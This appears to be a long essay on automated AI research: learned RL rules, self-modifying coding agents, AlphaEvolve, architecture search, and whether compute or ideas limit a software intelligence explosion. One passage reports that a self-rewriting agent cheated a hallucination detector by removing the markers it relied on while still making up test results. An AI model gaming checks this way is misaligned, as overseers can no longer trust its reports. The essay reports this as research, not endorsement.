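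Byrnes's objection that searches learn too little from each test applies less here, because a meta-gradient shows which way to change every parameter of the rule. Calculating meta-gradients takes a lot of compute, because it requires tracing the rule's effects through a series of updates to each agent. They also work only for things that can change gradually, so they can't be used to choose whether an agent should have a planner. People still chose the agents' networks and the environments.

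Oh and colleagues trained the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed existing RL rules. They then tested it unchanged on two collections not used in training, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. It did well there too, although the screens and possible actions were quite different. They added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, then tested the two rules on three more games: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Disco103 reached human-level scores in Crafter and came close to the best existing algorithm in Sokoban.

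Performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments, and with the total experience. This is some of the best evidence that a search can keep improving as it grows. The comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 doesn't show which of these factors mattered most, because the environments added for Disco103 were also harder. The trend fits an earlier result in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), which Oh also led. There, a rule found in a few toy environments carried over to some Atari games but was only competitive with human-designed rules.

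The search also used little compute by the standards of large companies. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Even if every core ran at full speed, the total would be about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, 40% of the compute used for OpenAI Five and less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's. DeepMind could run a much larger search, but it might have more trouble finding another thousand games as varied as the first hundred.

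### Testing the discovered rule elsewhere

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried to get around the shortage of games by generating them with random neural networks. In each game, an agent receives 32 numbers that describe the current state and chooses among four actions, and a random network calculates the next state. The reward depends partly on another random network and partly on how often the agent picks the same actions as a hidden strategy. Gaspard kept 16 games in which an ordinary RL algorithm did better than simple patterns of actions, and ran DiscoRL's procedure on them for 225 million steps, compared with the about 34 billion steps Disco57 took to reach its best version.

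The experiment took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the tests, including four generated games kept out of discovery and six made by people. Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 rule and DQN, an RL algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015. These are the average scores on the human-made games, where higher is better:

| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
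|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, including two Atari games from the family DiscoRL had trained on. The comparison isn't a fair test of DeepMind's claims, because Gaspard's agents were small, read the game's memory instead of its pictures, and trained for 4 million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents had trained for 20 to 200 million. But the result suggests that the rule's advantage depends on conditions roughly like those in which it was discovered. A company would have to check the rule against ordinary algorithms before adopting it for a new kind of agent.

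The rule from random games scored below DQN on all six. The generated games may be too similar, or 225 million steps may be too few, and one run isn't enough to tell which. All the games end after 128 steps and give a reward at every step, so they give little practice at working towards a distant goal. If games like these could replace human-made ones, more compute would directly produce more environments.

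Disco103 has also had mixed results in games where another agent learns at the same time. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a cooking game, Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and MAPPO scored 3.0, though MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with. In a short navigation task, a team using Disco103 improved, but when the agent was paired again with its original partner, it did slightly worse than before training. Disco103 overtook MAPPO on this task only after eight times as much training.

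### Agents that rewrite agents

Searching among scaffolds takes less compute because it doesn't require training a network for each candidate. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to write new agents as short Python programs. The model read an archive of earlier designs and their scores, proposed another design, fixed any bugs, and added the result to the archive. An agent might write several answers, have simulated experts criticize them, and combine the best parts. People chose the starting designs and the tests, and every agent used an older model, GPT-3.5.

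Each search tried only 25 or 30 new agents and cost a few hundred dollars. The best of these agents beat hand-designed ones by about 14 points on both reading comprehension and maths. Some designs also helped on other sets of maths problems and with other language models. But the agents used GPT-3.5, which made many mistakes that checking could correct, so the same designs may add less to a model that already checks its own work.

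In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The agent reads records of its failed tasks, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. A test on real programming bugs then scores the new version, and every version that still works goes into an archive. When choosing the next version to modify, the program is more likely to pick high scorers and versions with few offspring so far, so a mediocre version can still lead to better ones.

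After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The best scaffold also helped other models and worked in other programming languages.

The starting agent was deliberately bare, though, and the final score roughly matched that of the best open-source agents people had built. The useful changes were also familiar, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts and choosing among them. Trial and error showed which changes worked, but Claude's training data probably already described most of them.

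In a separate experiment, the agent also found a way to cheat. The researchers wanted it to stop claiming it had run tests when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, but it still made up results. A larger search would find more tricks like this, as well as more good designs.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the same basic method to programs in general. In *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the system runs and scores the edited programs, and the models base their next edits on a varied set of the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, which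 shortened the model's training time by about 1%.

The system needed thousands of proposals for a problem, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used a weaker language model. A model that knows more makes better guesses, so the search needs fewer of them. Results got worse when the team used only a smaller model. They also got worse when the team removed evolution and had the model edit the original program every time, so the model's knowledge wasn't sufficient on its own.

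DeepMind has since used AlphaEvolve on learning algorithms for several agents in games with hidden information, such as poker. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found a new variant of a standard method that outperformed the best existing ones. All these problems have a quick and reliable test, which a program for designing general agents would lack.

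### The "AlphaGo moment"

In July 2025 a team based mainly in Shanghai released a paper titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". After complaints about hype, the researchers renamed it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better kinds of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. Linear attention condenses the earlier words into a memory of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the memory can lose details.

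ASI-Arch started from a human design called DeltaNet and about 150 notes on 100 research papers. Language models proposed changes, wrote the code and analysed the results. The system trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters and described the results of 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

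The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average across 14 tests, almost three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a strong human design. But the advantage was smaller on tests that had played no part in the search:

| Average score at 1.3 billion parameters | Tests used in the search | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| Best discovered design | 57.28 | 44.99 |
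| Average of the five discovered designs | 56.53 | 45.03 |

The differences are small enough for a single test to matter. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet overall, and most of that gap came from one reading test on which it was nearly seven points behind. The comparison also trained every design on the same amount of text, although the discovered designs ran more slowly. DeltaNet could have processed about 21% more text in the time the fastest of them took to train. Some of the discovered designs' gain might disappear if every design had the same computing time.

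Xu and colleagues also found that the number of record-setting designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. In the first version of their paper, they called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. A search that learned nothing would also produce linear growth if about 6% of its proposals met the same fixed standard. The scores of the best 50 designs kept rising, but they would also rise in a growing random sample. Comparing ASI-Arch with a random search of the same size that used the same language models would show how much ASI-Arch had learned from its results.

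The researchers had a language model identify the source of each part of each design. For the 105 best designs, it attributed 48.6% of the parts to the notes on human papers, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. For the rest, the shares were 51.9%, 37.7% and 10.4%. The best designs therefore drew somewhat more on earlier experiments and less on original ideas. These labels are rough, because an earlier experiment may itself have tested an idea from a paper, and an "original" idea may come from the training of the model that proposed it.

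How people set up the search also made a large difference. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a usable network in 37.4% of its attempts, and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program similar to AlphaEvolve, did so in 8.3%. A successor, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the approach to training data and learning algorithms. It claims nearly the same advantage over Mamba2 as ASI-Arch did, but it isn't an independent confirmation because it started with the same number of notes from the same number of papers.

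### Fewer and larger trials

Another group tried far fewer designs and tested each one more thoroughly. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents notes on a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. The agents made 80 proposals, two reviewers rejected weak ones, and the system trained 63 candidates with 150 million parameters each.

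A formula decided which agent would make the next proposal:

priority = average past gain + c × √(ln(total proposals) / this agent's proposals)

The first part favours agents whose designs have improved on the best so far. The second favours agents that have had few chances, and the constant c sets its weight. Recent proposals count for more in all these quantities.

Training the 63 candidates took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 1,773 small candidates in ASI-Arch took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. These figures exclude the compute used by the language models, which may be considerable when 16 copies of Astra generate long reasoning about every proposal.

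The winning design began with one agent's suggestion to add a second, simpler memory to GDN2, a recent human design. Two other agents refined the idea. The next version predicted text better but was worse at reasoning and at finding facts in a long passage. A fourth agent examined that result, concluded that the two memories were correcting errors in the wrong order, and swapped them. Byrnes counts studying failures as an advantage of human researchers, but here an agent did it.

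Liu and colleagues gave each design equal training compute and then tested the winner at 1.3 billion parameters:

| Test | GDN2 | Winning design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts, quick test during search | 28.9 | 50.0 |
| Finding facts, full test at 150 million | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| Finding facts, full test at 1.3 billion | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Common-sense reasoning, full test at 150 million | 43.6 | 43.3 |
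| Common-sense reasoning, full test at 1.3 billion | 52.7 | 54.5 |

The large gain in finding facts mostly disappeared in the full test, which required the model to write the answer itself, and almost entirely disappeared in the larger network. The larger network gained nearly two points on reasoning, although the smaller one had lost slightly. The design also predicted text better at both sizes. It seems to be an improvement, but the quick tests were a poor guide to where it would help.

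Running the search for longer helped only under some conditions. The best design came on the 68th proposal and scored 1.04 on a scale where GDN2 scores zero. When the agents had no notes on different fields, their best design scored 0.54 and came on the 22nd proposal. The remaining 58 proposals did not improve on it. Without memories of their own earlier work, the agents reached 0.56, and when they took turns in a fixed order, they reached 0.76. Each version ran only once, so luck may explain part of these differences. Still, an agent that already has Astra's knowledge apparently benefits from being directed to a particular part of it.

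Giving a search too much freedom can also worsen its results. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), a language model scored 28.6 when it freely wrote the code for new image networks and 33.4 when it could only choose among structured edits collected from existing code. That code already contains much of what people know about good designs, so the restriction gives the search another form of human help.

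Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only predicting text, as many automated research systems do. The winning design was much better at predicting the last word of a passage (a perplexity of 46.4 instead of 52.3) but worse at reasoning and at finding facts. All three are narrow skills compared with coping with an unfamiliar job.

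## Is research held back by compute or by ideas?

An automated search like ASI-Arch can propose designs indefinitely, but testing each one takes compute. In ordinary research, people propose the designs. If good ideas are scarcer than the compute to test them, more compute will do little to speed up research. The methods used in current language models offer some evidence, because outsiders can estimate how much compute went into discovering each method and how much the method helped.

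### The experiments behind 36 improvements

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements that two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, relied on. For each one, he estimated the total training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, about twice GPT-1's training compute. Grok 4's final training run took more than 12 million times as much compute as the transformer experiments.

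Later changes to the architecture generally took more compute:

| Change | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU, a type of layer with a new activation function | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position embedding, which encodes the order of words | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
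| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeekMoE, a version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention, which also saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

A mixture of experts is a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any one word.

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways to do exactly the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to see whether the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. To test one method of splitting a model across many chips, researchers used GPUs with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

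Among the other 27, the compute per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. Chips got cheaper much more slowly, so researchers were spending more. Frontier training compute grew faster still, at about fivefold a year, so published experiments have been getting larger in absolute terms but smaller compared with the biggest training runs.

Barnett asked whether governments could slow this kind of progress by limiting compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically. But if the trends continue to 2028, a typical improvement will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s, and limits at that level might have more effect.

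His estimates for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a fourteenth of GPT-4's training compute. This leaves out failed experiments, early trials that never reached a paper, and later tests at larger sizes, and a company can't choose to run only the experiments that succeed. If the published experiments were just 1% of the total, the whole effort would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than a third of Grok 4's final run. On these figures, the largest AI companies could easily have run the experiments much earlier if somebody had thought of them.

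However, Barnett's list excludes anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, as well as RL, where experiments have also become expensive. It also gives equal weight to small and large improvements.

### Two changes that mattered more at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each change helped. It starts from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made pretraining language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a model that took 22,000 GPU-hours to train with 2012 methods would take one GPU-hour with 2023 methods.

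To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together made the network only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7. With generous allowances for changes they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain for small networks stayed below a factor of 100.

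Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in changes that help more as compute grows. An activation function that halves the compute needed does so for small and large networks alike, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale in their experiments. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced in language models, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues at larger scales, the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of large models in 2017, and hundreds of times as much by 2023.

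The other change of this kind was a new way of dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the network. In 2022, the Chinchilla study from DeepMind found that the network and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The two methods perform about equally well in small runs, but the gap in performance widens in larger ones.

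| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on logarithms, which means that two successive tenfold gains would each count for half.

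People who think ideas are the bottleneck can point to the first row. One new architecture, found on eight GPUs, gave the same benefit as a 352-fold increase in compute. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so LSTMs would have needed more than four years of that growth to match it. The result also supports looking for new architectures, since refinements to an existing one added little.

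People who think compute is the bottleneck can point out that the same architecture gave only about an eightfold advantage in the smallest tests. The rest of its advantage appeared as companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over the same time. They suggest that algorithms seemed to improve steadily because compute grew steadily, rather than because researchers kept having good ideas at the same rate.

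Measured progress can be fast even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year without changing the design. Its advantage over an LSTM of the same year grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

Each side is partly right, because the gain came from the transformer and the extra compute together. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would have been only a moderately useful improvement without the extra compute.

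The numbers are uncertain. The networks had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend their trends to models thousands of times larger. A well-tuned LSTM might also do better, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain.

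In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they credit better algorithms. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this is far more progress than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would suggest for a model of modest size. Better training data and software that uses chips more fully could explain some of the difference, because the experiments tested neither.

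### Can small experiments find large gains?

If the biggest algorithmic improvements show their full value only in large models, researchers may need large models to find them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the biggest improvements have usually been of this kind. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help models of any size, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models and may harm them.

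They tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent ones together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. From earlier research, they estimated that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, and that compute-dependent changes made up perhaps 99% of all the gains so far. Josephson concludes that having a lot of compute is a major advantage in research, because it lets a company test ideas that look unpromising at small scale.

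One of his examples is multi-query attention. When a language model generates text, it stores some numbers about every earlier word so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In ordinary attention, several parts called heads each keep their own set of these numbers. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set, which saves a great deal of memory in a large model but too little to matter in a small one.

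A critic replied that Josephson had answered the wrong question, because a method may help large models much more than small ones and still be easy to discover with small ones. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in less than a day. Multi-query attention was also the only compute-dependent change that Josephson's team tested. They measured its effect on training, but its purpose is to make a finished model run faster, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much memory it will save in a large model.

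The critic has the stronger argument about the transformer. It was already well ahead of the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest tests, so a search that dropped weak candidates early would have kept it. Barnett's estimate for the original experiments is also close to the critic's figure. But examples like the transformer are the most successful ideas of their time, and an idea that helps enormously is probably easier to spot in a small test than one that helps by 20%. Patel also pointed out to Sutskever that a small test may not be enough to get an idea widely adopted.

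The Chinchilla recipe is a better example for Josephson. The 2020 recommendation came from smaller experiments and was wrong for large models. Correcting it took about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, roughly 2,600 times as much as the transformer's experiments. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the models' small size and partly to avoidable choices, such as not counting some of a network's parameters. More careful small experiments might therefore have found at least some of the error.

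Studies of many architectures have also found that results don't always carry over. Narang and colleagues found this when they moved transformer changes into a different codebase. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues trained ten kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the best one could change with size. The ranking of ScaleRL's settings also changed when training runs got longer.

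As in RL, extrapolating from small tests at several sizes works better than ranking designs at one size. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss this way, using runs with no more than a thousandth of its compute. The method is more reliable for familiar designs than for new ones. It also raises the minimum compute needed to test each candidate, and therefore the compute needed for a staged search.

### How well can researchers replace compute?

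A company short of chips can ask its researchers to plan experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner and learn more from each result. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

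F is the effective amount of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If K and L both double, F doubles.

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input and γ is 0.5, so that F is 1. It then gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes:

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

If σ is 2, it becomes:

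F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3

The difference grows quickly as the company adds more labour:

| Research labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, ten times the labour brings the company close to that ceiling. When σ is 0.83, the ceiling is so high that the company might not notice it for a long time. When σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, but ten times the labour still produces much less than ten times the research.

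The formula works the same way in reverse: if σ is 0.5, ten times the compute with no extra researchers would also bring only 1.8 times as much research. A low σ therefore means that whichever input is scarcer will soon be the bottleneck, whether that is compute or researchers.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per researcher. If the relative price of compute halves, the formula predicts four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5.

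The price of compute fell sharply during those years, and the companies' compute per employee rose even faster. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute quite easily.

The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the relevant price is that of one such experiment. That price rose during those years because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grew with them.

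So the same 27 data points suggest either that compute is easy to replace or that it is almost impossible to, depending on whether a small experiment is a good substitute for a large one. Josephson and his critic disagreed about the same question. Whitfill and Wu note that the first estimate uses better data. But they also note that accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate's model were correct.

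Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI suggest that experiments may have taken a much larger share, and it may have changed a lot over time. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and similar sources.

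### Davidson's objections to a hard limit

The value of σ matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because research labour could then grow thousands of times faster than compute. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. Such an explosion can't go very far if compute imposes a low ceiling.

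Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ceiling on the speed of AI research is probably high. People who expect a low ceiling often take their value of σ from other industries. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Davidson thinks this is implausibly slow for a company with an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. Compared with a washing-machine factory, such a company would have more ways to speed up its work, because its researchers could improve every part of the software, invent much better experiments and run many of them at smaller sizes.

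He also thinks the factory data is a poor guide to such an extreme case. It comes from places where the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, while AI might increase research labour by a factor of a thousand or a million. The data covers factories that hired more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might do this in days instead of years.

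His most interesting objection is that researchers need experiments rather than compute. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both inputs and raise the ceiling.

Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that their number stays the same because better algorithms make the largest models more capable without freeing any chips. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much rarer over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not slow over that period.

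Josephson replies that the experiments companies now call small use dozens or hundreds of H100s. These experiments are tiny next to a frontier run but far larger than any that researchers could afford a few years ago, and they may be just large enough to reveal which ideas will scale. Barnett's figures are consistent with this, since experiments grew steadily in absolute size while shrinking relative to the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results raise another problem for Davidson's argument. If most of the measured progress came from using one architecture at ever larger sizes, that progress would have continued through the past decade even if researchers couldn't run enough large experiments. In that case, we can't infer from it what would happen if compute stopped growing.

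Davidson's last argument is that there are several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. One way is to build better scaffolds, as OpenAI showed when it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's memory settings. Davidson's argument is a good reason to expect some progress with fixed compute, but the gains from any one source may run out.

He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a range in which limits on compute would hardly slow the early stages but could matter a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI research will produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative, and they rest mainly on his judgement about what a great many clever researchers could do.

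### What AI researchers had achieved by 2026

By 2026, AI companies were reporting large effects from using AI in their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these reports. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people did in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share was 1% or less at the start.

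Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, especially if researchers then have to wait for a chip to run it on. The companies also produced these figures themselves. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, people estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or compute. In their model, it is enough if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

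1. The return to research measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so this is about 1.
2. The second number is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable.
3. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The estimate is 6.5, with capability measured on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

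The second number would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff believe, each point raised it by about 9% on average, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller than the effect on people's tasks. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

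This calculation is very rough. It has almost no direct evidence for the second number, and its first number uses an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also threaten the third, which assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If the company also doubles T to 20, C rises to 400.

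They offer a good reply to their own example. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and companies wanted such algorithms. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university researchers often do. If so, the history of the transformer shows what researchers found while compute was growing, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might find something else.

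So far, extra spending on AI agents that do research seems to bring quickly diminishing returns. METR gave an agent the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but it had mostly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars, including the cost of its experiments. It ran out of good ideas rather than chips, at least within the budget METR gave it. This result comes from a single run, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

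Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a result is quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and to help less with designing architectures, where a proper test takes a lot of compute. This unevenness limits the total gain. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the compute used to train a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 55% of the original, and it cannot fall below 50% without progress on the other step.

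The same thing can happen with the tasks in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes between AI that does its existing share of the work more cheaply and AI that takes over tasks only people could do before. Research needs all of its tasks done, so even if AI's existing share became almost free, the company would still have to wait for its human researchers. The paper's model excludes experiment compute by design, though a shortage of it could hold up research even after AI had taken over every human task.

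A company that replaces its human researchers with AI has to divide its compute between running the AI researchers and running their experiments, so a shortage affects both. Josephson's critic guessed that cutting a company's compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with the present human researchers, but about 3.5 times slower if AI did all the research. If those guesses are roughly right, compute is already an important limit and would become a tighter one as research labour became cheap. A company with AI researchers could easily fill in design files for a million new architectures, but it would still have to choose a few to train at full size.

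## How much experience and how many tasks does learning need?

Every architecture in such a search would also need an environment to practise in. In a video game, practice takes only compute. With a robot or in a hospital, experience accumulates only as fast as events happen in the real world, and a simulation can replace it only if someone builds a good one. Whether compute is the bottleneck therefore depends partly on how much practice an agent needs and where that practice comes from.

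### AlphaStar's 200 years of practice

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base, and they see only what is near their own units. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, then set up a league in which hundreds of versions of the agent improved by playing one another. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training. Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that 200 years of play amounts to about ten million games.

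Professionals also practise a lot, but far less than that. Shaun Clark, a StarCraft II professional, told PC Gamer that he played about twelve hours a day during the week and eight at weekends. At that pace, he would need about 440 years to match 200 years of continuous play. *The structure of performance and training in esports* cites interviews with 115 elite players of various games, who trained for an average of 5.28 hours a day and would need about 900 years at that rate.

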